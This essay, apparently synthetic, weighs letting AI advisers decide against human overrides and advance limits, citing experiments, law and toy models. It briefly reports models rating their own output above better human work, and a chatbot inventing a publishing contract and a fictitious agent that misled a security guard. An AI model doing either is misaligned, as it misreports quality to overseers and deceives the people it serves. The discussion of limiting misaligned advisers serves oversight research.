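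This example uses invented numbers to show how these two facts interact. The agency wants an investigation whenever the chance that a child is in danger is at least 30%, and the worker wants one only at 50% or more. For the agency, investigating is worth 7 if the child is in danger and −3 if not. The algorithm estimates a 60% chance of danger for each report in a group. If the agency acts on the score alone, it investigates all of them, for an average value of 3.00 per report. The table shows what happens if the worker decides instead.

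| Risk after the worker's own inquiries | Reports investigated | Average value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Still 60%, because the worker learns nothing | All | 3.00 |
| 45% in half of cases, 75% in the other half | Half | 2.25 |
| 20% in a third of cases, 80% in the rest | Two thirds | 3.33 |

In the middle row, the worker drops the reports at 45%, which the agency would want investigated. The agency would do better with no human involved, or even with a worker who knew nothing. In the bottom row, the worker's inquiries settle whether to investigate, and the agency would agree with every decision if it had the same information. Xu proves that, in general, handing the decision to a person strictly helps only if their private information can move the estimate to either side of the disputed range, here 30% to 50%.

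If the agency can choose which reports to pass to the worker, it is never worse off with a better-informed worker, because it can withhold the reports at 60%. The harm comes from a rule that a person must decide every case. Xu interprets Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, as such a rule. That reading is rather strict, since a person can oversee a system without deciding each case.

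Xu also proves that having an algorithm can be worse than having none. Suppose reports have an average risk of 25%, and a worker's inquiries point the right way 80% of the time. Without an algorithm, worrying findings raise the estimated risk to 57% and the worker investigates, and the average value to the agency is 0.95.

If a weak algorithm is added that puts half the reports at 15% and half at 35%, the average value falls to 0.79. When a report scored 15% produces worrying findings, the risk rises only to 41%, so the worker drops a case that the agency would want investigated. A sharper algorithm, which put half the reports at 5% and half at 45%, would raise the average value to 1.10. Xu finds that the best design sometimes gives less information on one side, which here means less reassurance about low-risk reports. Workers who noticed this might stop trusting the scores.

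Both results require that the person's priorities differ from the organisation's and that the person's private information leaves some uncertainty. Those conditions are common, but Xu proves only that harmful cases exist when they hold, and does not estimate how many. The model also assumes that the organisation knows the person's priorities and that the person weighs evidence correctly. It does not always favour letting the software decide. In the example with the weak algorithm, the agency would get only 0.25 if it acted on the scores without the worker.

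### What people prefer and what they earn

The bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues tested whether people choose the arrangement that serves them best. Each of the 81 groups played with the Advisor, the Coach and the Delegate in random order. On each turn one player offered a trade, for example seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody could see the others' values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three kinds of help, and players could choose to play without help on any turn.

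The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the largest possible total gain. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7%.

| Help available | Change in the group's share, in percentage points | Players who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |
| None | – | 21% |

Players clearly preferred the Advisor, but the gain from the Delegate is less certain. The gain is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033) but not after correcting for tests of three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10), and Zhu and colleagues call the trend suggestive. The comparison also relies on players from an earlier study, who may have differed in unmeasured ways.

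Some evidence supports the researchers' explanation that players altered or ignored good suggestions. In Advisor games, accepted trades that began with the model's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players devised alone. Yet players asked the Advisor for help with only 55% of their offers, and they changed 29% of the offers it suggested, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Only about 30% of players changed an offer after hearing from the Coach.

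This cannot be the full explanation, because players used the Delegate for just under half of their offers and made the rest themselves. Even so, groups with a Delegate reached about 62% of the possible gain, slightly more than the 59.5% that three AI players achieved in simulation. Luck or differences between the two studies may account for some of the gain. The time limit also put the Advisor and the Coach at a disadvantage. The model took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to respond, which left players less time to think about its advice, whereas the Delegate acted for them.

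Even if the gain is real, the players weren't necessarily foolish to want to check the model's work, since nobody had told them that it traded better than people do. The experiment is good evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to which arrangement earns most, at least before they know how good the adviser is.

### How large the gain can be, and how uneven

Newer systems can outperform people by far more than Gemini 2.5 Flash did at trading chips. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without. On cases from emergency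 departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

With a gap this wide, a veto can do a lot of damage. If a physician who is right 36% of the time overruled the system in a randomly chosen 10% of difficult cases, accuracy would fall from 83% to about 78%. The veto would help only if the physician could pick out cases in which the system was more likely than the physician to be wrong. Studies in radiology and other fields have examined whether professionals can do this.

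The physicians in the study worked alone, but TechCrunch pointed out that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the system beats the people who would normally decide. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is planning research with real patients at a Boston hospital.

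Results are quite different on open-ended office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

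These two models' general scores would have given an employer no reason to expect a 17-point difference at work. The results support the advice to decide one kind of problem at a time, and suggest that the comparison needs repeating often. Less than a month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% in the first round of Epoch's tests. The comparison can't be left to the software, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

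### Who defines "better"

All these comparisons depend on how someone defines a better decision. In the child protection example, the worker who dropped the reports at 45% made the agency worse off by its own standard, under which an investigation is worthwhile once the risk reaches 30%. By the worker's standard of 50%, with an investigation worth 5 if the child is in danger and −5 if not, the same decisions improve the result. Letting the worker decide is then worth 1.25 on average, while investigating every report at 60% is worth 1.00. Better data can't settle which standard is right, because the two differ on how much a needless investigation matters compared with a missed one.

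The bargaining experiment has the same difficulty, because it measured success by the value of the chips. Zhu and colleagues note that players tended to favour modest, even swaps, which lowered the total but can signal fairness and build trust. Those benefits matter little in a single game with strangers, but colleagues who bargain over a budget every year might be right to accept a smaller total in return for them. Diagnosis is an easier case, since almost everyone agrees that a correct diagnosis is better than a wrong one.

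People who favour letting the better decider decide reply that somebody's priorities govern the decision in any case, and that a stated objective is easier to inspect and correct than a person's habits. If the yoghurt software counts waste double, the company can find that number, argue about it and change it for every shop by the evening. A manager who dislikes waste may never have put a figure on it, and persuading 200 managers to change takes much longer. Xu's work gives this argument some support. When a social worker drops a case, the record doesn't show whether the worker knew something reassuring or was reluctant to investigate, and Xu notes that even researchers find it hard to tell the two apart.

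The reply is strongest for software like the ordering program, which has an explicit numerical objective. It is weaker for language models, whose priorities come largely from training and aren't written down as numbers a buyer could look up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* assumes an adviser with consistent aims, but acknowledges that neural-network systems may have preferences that shift with context. A company can still test such a system on sample cases, but it could test a manager in much the same way, so the software loses part of its advantage.

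A written objective also makes mistakes uniform. If the company sets the weight on waste wrongly, every shop makes the same error on the same day, whereas the errors of 200 managers partly cancel out. The company can correct the weight quickly, but only if it checks for such errors. The people who bear the consequences often can't see or change the objective. The saver can't see how her provider weighs its own funds against others, and a cashier can't change what the roster program counts as a good week.

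## The case for keeping a person who can override the adviser

People who want to keep a human override give four main reasons. A person may know something the adviser doesn't, someone has to answer for the decision, the people it affects deserve a hearing, and making one's own decisions may be valuable whatever the result. These reasons support different rights. The argument from knowledge supports letting the shop manager change Saturday's roster, because he has read the council's notice about the street. The cashiers have to work the roster and can't change it themselves, so the argument for a hearing applies to them. Only the argument from knowledge fails outright if overrides make decisions less accurate.

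### Knowledge the adviser lacks

A better forecasting method wouldn't help the manager's software account for the street closure, because the closure isn't in its data. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives a similar example from warehouses, where one AI system decides that a product needs reordering and another then picks the supplier and schedules the transport. Herrmann argues that a person must be able to review the order before it goes further and change its timing or quantity to suit the situation.

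A person who forecasts worse than the software on average can still be worth keeping if he sometimes has news that the software lacks. Suppose the manager has such news on one Saturday in ten. On those days the software's roster causes a loss of 16 and his causes a loss of 4. On ordinary Saturdays the software's roster causes a loss of 1, while his still causes a loss of 4.

| Who decides | Average loss per Saturday |
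|---|---|
| The manager, always | 4.00 |
| The software, always | 2.50 |
| The manager when he has news, otherwise the software | 1.30 |
| The same, but he also overrides half of the ordinary Saturdays | 2.65 |

The right to override nearly halves the loss if he uses it only on days when he has news. If he also overrides the adviser on more than about 44% of ordinary Saturdays, the shop would do better if he didn't have that right.

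The argument therefore depends on people recognising when they know better, which they may not be able to do. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, note that AI systems rarely give any sign that they are about to fail. A radiologist can pause an MRI scan if they see that the patient isn't holding their breath, and pilots learn what to do when each warning light comes on. But someone using an AI system often has only its output and a general accuracy figure, and the system can report high confidence in a wildly wrong answer.

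This objection is stronger against a hunch than against the manager's change to Saturday's roster. He knows that the street is closing and that nobody has entered this into the software, so he doesn't need the software to warn him. If he only has a feeling that the yoghurt forecast looks high, he has no such reason to think he has better information.

The manager could also give the software the missing fact and let it redo the roster. In Herrmann's classification of interventions, a user can reject a decision, edit it, change the data or thresholds behind it for the current case, or change them for a whole type of future case. Herrmann ranks changing the data as more mentally demanding than editing the result. It could be less work for the manager, since he would enter "street closed" instead of planning a new roster himself, but only if the software has some basis for estimating how a closed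 street affects sales.

Herrmann also wants every intervention to expire, so that the software returns to normal after that Saturday and the manager doesn't have to remember to undo his change. If users have to intervene repeatedly, Herrmann recommends replacing or reconfiguring the system.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Nobody can dismiss, fine or shame a program. If a roster leaves a cashier alone at closing time and she gets hurt, the manager can blame the software, the company can blame the vendor, and the vendor can reply that the company chose the settings. If one person had the power to change the roster, that person can explain it and had a reason to check it beforehand. This argument depends on the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have decided differently.

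The same idea counts against many real arrangements in which a person approves decisions but has little chance of changing them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) reviews research on human oversight which found that people can become complacent and rely too much on software even when they keep formal authority over the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If a company gives a shop manager twenty minutes to check 300 order lines, and each line takes half a minute, he can check only 40. He has formal control over the other 260, but it would be unfair to blame him for their errors.

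Someone can also be held responsible for a decision that no one can override. A carmaker is liable for faulty brakes even though no employee approves each press of the pedal, and a legislature could make employers liable for their software's rosters in the same way. That would compensate the injured cashier and give the company a reason to buy better software.

Liability works less well where people need reasons as well as money. A parent under investigation by a child protection agency wants to know why, and a caseworker who looked into the case can explain. But the caseworker needs enough time and information to have formed a view. The need for someone to answer for decisions is therefore as much a reason to make the adviser's recommendations easy to check as to make them easy to override.

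### A hearing for the people affected

Unlike the saver, a cashier who is given an inconvenient shift can only ask someone else to change it. Ji argues that researchers studying human oversight focus on the professional who uses the system and pay too little attention to whether the person affected by a decision can understand, question and change it.

A hearing can improve a decision, because the cashier may know things the software and the manager don't, such as when her son's nursery closes. Supporters think she deserves a hearing even if the roster stays the same. Someone who has to live by a decision can reasonably expect to hear the reasons for it and give her side to a person who could change it.

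Computer scientists and philosophers have studied part of this as recourse, a person's ability to get an unfavourable automated decision reversed. Ji recounts that early work proposed telling people what would have to be different for them to get another result. A refused borrower might learn that she would have got the loan with $3,000 more in annual income. Later work required that the change be within her power and that she have a realistic way to make it. Ji objects that all of this begins after someone else has decided what counts as success. A cashier might learn how to raise her reliability score without ever getting to ask whether swapping a shift should count as unreliable.

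The burden of getting a hearing falls on the person who wants it. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. To get an explanation, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou. A chatbot inventing things is different from an institution making a decision about someone, but the guard's journey shows how much effort it can take to reach a person. Ji argues that disadvantaged people are the least able to bear this burden.

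The main objection is that hearings help only the people who ask for them, who may not be those with the best case. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 200 people and 50 of them appeal. Even if the reviewer corrects all 50 errors, the other 150 people still have no loan, and they may be the ones with the least time or confidence. Finding and fixing the fault in the software would help all 200. Appeals can help uncover that fault, but only if enough people find it easy to appeal.

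A program could also take the cashier's new facts and recalculate the roster, perhaps faster and more consistently than a manager. That would deal with wrong or missing data, but if the rule itself were unsuitable for her, somebody would still need the authority to depart from it.

### What people will pay to decide for themselves

People may keep a decision simply because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. Economists have to remove that motive to find out whether people value deciding for its own sake.

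*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people value keeping a decision beyond the money it brings them. The experiment first found the point at which each participant was only just willing to hand a decision about a joint project to a partner. At that point, keeping the decision and handing it over each amounted to a gamble over sums of money. Participants later priced the same two gambles with no decision attached. Anyone who cared only about money would have priced them equally, but the large majority put a higher price on the gamble that came from handing over the decision, so they had been giving up money to keep the decision.

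Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also asked participants how likely each was to be right. Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but would have done so only 56.4% of the time if they had used their stated beliefs to maximize their expected earnings. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because participants' beliefs would already reflect any overconfidence.

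A more recent and simpler experiment, *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026), used ten choices to find two lotteries that a participant liked equally, then measured how much the participant would pay to pick one of them instead of letting another person pick. The average across 1,422 online participants was 5.0% of the lottery's expected value. About 54% would pay to choose, at an average of 14%, while 27% would pay *not* to choose, at an average of 9%. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the result, because the average was 5.6% among the half of participants whose choices were highly consistent.

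In all three experiments, the alternative was to let another person decide. People seem to mind less when a machine decides. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average payment fell by half. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), a study of 5,639 participants, also found that people delegated moral decisions more to an AI than to a person.

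Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that people's reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for themselves. If so, better explanations and accuracy figures will reduce that reluctance only partly. The results also suggest that the saver would pay less to keep a decision from her robo-adviser than from a human adviser, so the 8% to 15% that Owens and colleagues measured may be too high for her.

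It is unclear how these percentages apply to a pension. Five per cent of a $300,000 pension is $15,000, and none of these experiments shows that people would pay anything like that. Freundt and colleagues warn that the preference may depend heavily on context. The argument also has a moral limit. The saver may reasonably accept a smaller pension for the satisfaction of running it, but a doctor who enjoys making diagnoses can't ask patients to accept worse ones.

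### How the value of deciding changes the comparison

The saver's model can include this value as *a*, the amount she gains from making a choice herself. Deciding alone then costs her 6 − *a* instead of 6. If she delegates, she gains *a* only when she overrides the adviser, which is equivalent to reducing her override cost by *a*. The table shows how large *a* must be before she should keep the decision.

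| Override cost *k* | She should decide alone if *a* is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.35 |

When overriding has a low cost, she can get most of both benefits by leaving the easy decisions to the adviser and making the ones she cares about herself. At *k* = 3, she would give up the adviser only if she valued deciding at more than half the total cost of doing it, whereas at *k* = 6 a slight preference for deciding would be enough.

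For someone who dislikes deciding, *a* is negative. If it is −1, deciding alone costs 7 and delegating at *k* = 5 costs 5.78, so the advantage of delegating rises from 0.60 to 1.22. A rule that made everyone choose for themselves would suit the majority in Freundt's experiment but leave the 27% who would pay to avoid choosing worse off.

The table assumes that the saver gets the value of control, *a*, only when she makes a choice. If just being able to override gave her all of it, *a* would reduce the cost of both options equally, and delegating at *k* = 5 would stay ahead by 0.60 however much she valued control.

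### How much control people want

One set of experiments suggests that many people will rely on a model if they can make small changes to its predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to take the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, 73% did.

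A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Permitted change to each prediction | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Participants cared a good deal about having some control but hardly at all about how much. They also made more accurate predictions when they could adjust the model, because more of them used it. People who want decisions made by whoever makes them better, person or machine, can therefore also support a limited override, because it helps get people to accept a good adviser.

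The result is less reassuring for people who value control for its own sake. A change of 2 percentiles is small next to an average error of 17.5, yet allowing it persuaded almost as many people to use the model as allowing a change of 10. A provider could win clients' acceptance with a slider that barely affects their portfolios, without giving them any real control. The experiments used a simple model and a task in which participants had nothing personal at stake, so savers might be harder to satisfy.

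*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about AI agents that can carry out whole tasks. Each person saw one task from each of nine areas of life and was asked how much of the task they would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it. Only 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none".

| Area | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) | "None" | "The entire amount" |
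|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Opinion on personal finance was unusually divided, with large groups at both ends. Across all areas, people trusted a human working with an AI about as much as a human alone, and trusted both more than an AI alone.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe how the AI should do the task. Many wanted it to do most of the work and leave the final step to them. One person wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers call this bounded autonomy and make it a central finding, but people explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say in only 8.8% of the answers. Others may have assumed they would have that control, since nobody asked them about it directly.

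The survey also allows a rough comparison of motives. After adjustment for other factors, one extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more automation, while one extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less. The wish to do things for oneself was therefore a much weaker predictor than trust, which fits poorly with Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's conclusion. However, the survey recorded opinions about imagined tasks, while participants in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's study made choices that affected their pay. Most survey respondents also already had a positive attitude towards AI.

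### Autonomy as competence and authenticity

How much people will pay to make a decision themselves doesn't show how much deciding is worth. Many philosophers think the value of deciding comes from autonomy, which Buijsman and colleagues define as the ability to decide and act according to values that are significantly one's own. They divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to reason, plan and control oneself well enough to pursue one's aims. Authenticity means that those aims are one's own and don't result from manipulation or other illegitimate influence.

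On this account, overriding the adviser doesn't by itself make the saver autonomous, even if she makes every decision herself. If she can't tell a good portfolio from a bad one, her choice lacks competence. If she wanted a secure income at 70, but months of messages about yearly returns have led her to care about those instead, her choice lacks authenticity. She could also delegate most decisions and still have a lot of autonomy.

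Buijsman and colleagues say that people often give up autonomy in one task to gain more of it in pursuing their higher-level goals. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may not have lost anything important if she builds better software with an AI's help. Similarly, the saver who leaves rebalancing to the software has more time for the life that the pension is supposed to pay for. Buijsman and colleagues think it is more serious to lose judgement about what to aim for than to lose the ability to code or do mental arithmetic.

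That suggests letting the adviser buy and sell while the saver decides when to retire and how much risk she can live with. Ji reaches a similar view from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions, which change a person's life and are hard to undo. Ullmann-Margalit distinguished *opting*, in which a person faces such a choice and makes it herself, from *drifting* into a future through inertia. A saver who never reconsiders the questionnaire she answered five years ago may drift into the retirement her answers implied without having chosen it, even if she ends up liking it.

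Large and small decisions aren't always separate. Each rebalancing is minor, but twenty years of them at 60% in shares help to determine when she can afford to stop working. Being able to change any single trade doesn't help much with this. Asking her each year whether her plans have changed might help more, although it would take up her time. Buijsman and colleagues recommend some deliberate friction of this kind, to slow people down and make them reflect on their values before they accept a recommendation. A high override cost instead slows people down when they try to reject one.

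### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article covers decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to the shop manager's stock order.

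Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software proposed. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, since the agency would have made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal control, but the court looked at who had real control. It left national courts to decide how strongly a lender must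 rely on a score for the ruling to apply.

The GDPR requires organisations to make these rights easier to use, and normally to charge nothing. But seeking an override can still take time and effort, because a reply can take a month or more and nothing limits the work of preparing a case.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be "a prohibition with limited exceptions". Member states received a first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), in February. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of it dropped the change. The Council was discussing a second version in April. The original wording applies until an amendment takes effect.

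Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties make it somewhat easier to check and override a system, but they do not set a minimum time for a review or give the people affected by a decision the power to override it.

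Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these systems. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers most of the duties in Chapter III, which contains Article 14 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the date and adds that some high-risk rules will start only in 2028. The separate Platform Work Directive has stricter rules for people who work through apps.

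The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in early 2026, organisations can make significant decisions by software alone on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The British rule relies more than the EU's on people objecting afterwards. The pension evidence suggests that many won't, since far fewer workers act when the default is to stay as they are.

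California goes furthest in requiring that an override be easy. Its privacy regulations apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. People can opt out of its use, unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Both the opt-out and the appeal must be easy to use and take few steps. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

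| Rule | Who can use the override | Cheap, or only available? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The person affected | Normally free of charge, with no limit on effort |
| AI Act Article 14 (from December 2027) | The person overseeing the system | Available, with design duties that should make it easier |
| UK 2025 Act | The person affected | Available on request |
| California regulations (deadline January 2027) | The person affected | Must be easy and take few steps |

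None of these rules sets a maximum caseload for reviewers, which is one reason critics say human review can give false assurance. California's rule also exempts employers from offering an opt-out when they use software only to assign work or set pay, as long as the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A cashier in California may therefore have no easier way to challenge her roster than asking her manager.

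## The case for limiting the adviser in advance

When the shop manager has time to check only 40 of his 300 order lines, the other 260 depend on choices people made months earlier about how heavily the software counts waste, what it orders if nobody intervenes, and which orders it may send without approval. When overriding is costly, whoever chose the adviser's objective, defaults and permissions has most of the control. The case for advance limits is that people should set them at that stage, because a single choice about the software then affects thousands of its later decisions.

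The manager also has to check and correct orders every week, whereas someone who forbids the software to order more than four days' stock of yoghurt has to work out that limit only once.

### Oversight that excuses a bad system

A right to override can also do harm by making a poor system look safe. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight, including the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Green argues that most research finds that people cannot provide this oversight. Requiring it anyway reassures legislators and the public, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.

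One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but it let judges consider them when sentencing if they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld the sentence in the case because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, yet a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and then its errors matter. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the scores were good enough to show to judges at all.

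Oversight can also shift the blame for a system's errors onto the people overseeing it. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use the system.

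*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) finds the same pattern in older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators relied on a tank that stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the person facing possible criminal charges was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency.

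These accidents show that a person with formal control of a system can shield those with more real control from blame. Elish chose them to illustrate an idea, so they aren't evidence of how often people take the blame for a system they barely control.

Green would move the main safeguard to before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to publish its reasons for thinking the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review and approval. An agency that trusted an algorithm only with frequent overrides would have to improve or drop it. This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system, but they would need to repeat the justification and review whenever a vendor changed the software substantially.

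### What a permitted range prevents and forgoes

A person can set a permitted range for an automated adviser, meaning the actions it may take without asking. This gives finer control than approving or rejecting the whole system. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) gave economists a standard way to analyse such limits. A principal lets a better-informed agent decide, but rules out some decisions in advance because the agent's aims differ from hers. A wider range lets the agent use more of his knowledge, but also gives him more room to pursue his own aims.

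Suppose a robo-adviser can work out exactly what percentage of each client's money should be in shares, and that the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The provider earns more from some products than others, so it has tilted the software by 20 percentage points. Clients don't know whether the tilt is towards shares or away from them. As in the saver's model, the loss is the square of the miss, measured in steps of five percentage points, so a 20-point miss means a loss of 16. A saver with an override cost of 12 would gain nothing by correcting it, because the error in her own choice would add the usual loss of 4, bringing her total to 16.

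The table shows what happens if the software must keep the portfolio within a band.

| Permitted percentage in shares | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0–100% (no limit) | 13.87 |
| 10–90% | 12.40 |
| 20–80% | 11.73 |
| 30–70% | 13.60 |
| 40–60% | 20.27 |
| Always 50% | 33.33 |

The best of these bands excludes 20 points at each end, which matches the size of the tilt. Narrowing the band further soon does more harm than the tilt itself, because it also stops the software from using its information about each client.

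A permitted range can reduce the harm from a preference mismatch only near its limits. If the software's tilt is towards shares, the 20–80% band mainly helps clients who should hold between 60% and 80%. Without a limit, the software gives each of them 20 points too much. With the ceiling, their average loss falls from 16 to 5.33. Clients who should hold more than 90% do worse with the ceiling. A client whose ideal is 100% would get it without the limit, but gets 80% with it and loses 16. The band doesn't help anyone whose ideal is below 60%, because the software can add its 20 points without reaching the ceiling.

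The band leaves the client better off by an average of 2.13 per decision if the provider has tilted the software, and worse off by the same amount if it hasn't. She should therefore want this particular band only if she thinks a tilt is more likely than not. If there is a tilt and working out the band takes effort worth 20, the average total benefit outweighs that effort by the tenth decision, without her having to check any trades.

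### When the size of the tilt is uncertain

A client is unlikely to know that the tilt is exactly 20 points. An example in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* covers an AI system that knows the ideal action but adds an upward bias of unknown size. In terms of the robo-adviser, the best ceiling on shares is

100% − √(average tilt² + variance of the tilt),

as long as no possible tilt is larger than the ceiling itself. The variance measures how uncertain the client is about the tilt, and it counts just as much as the square of the average. A tilt of exactly 20 points calls for a ceiling of 80%. So does an average tilt of 16 points with a standard deviation of 12, because 16² + 12² = 20².

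A larger average tilt and greater uncertainty about the tilt both call for a tighter limit. Reducing either one makes reducing the other more valuable. In the next table, each uncertain tilt is equally likely to be 15 points above or below its average.

| Average tilt | Loss if the tilt is certain | Loss if the tilt is uncertain | Saved by removing the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 21.6 (ceiling 70%) | 22.3 (ceiling 66%) | 0.7 |
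| 15 points | 7.2 (ceiling 85%) | 11.9 (ceiling 79%) | 4.7 |

If the adviser's average tilt is large, the client has to keep the ceiling low anyway, so making the adviser more predictable gains it little extra freedom. A smaller average tilt justifies a higher ceiling, and it then matters more whether the adviser will misuse its freedom. Work on giving AI systems the right aims and work on understanding those aims are therefore worth more together than separately.

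This result compares two kinds of adviser, one with a predictable tilt and one without. It does not measure the value of testing a particular adviser. If the client could find out whether hers tilted by 15 points or 45 and set the ceiling to match, she would save 2.5 on average. If the possible tilts were 0 and 30, the same test would save only 1.1. In this example, testing is therefore worth more when the average tilt is larger, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table.

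### Restricting what the adviser knows

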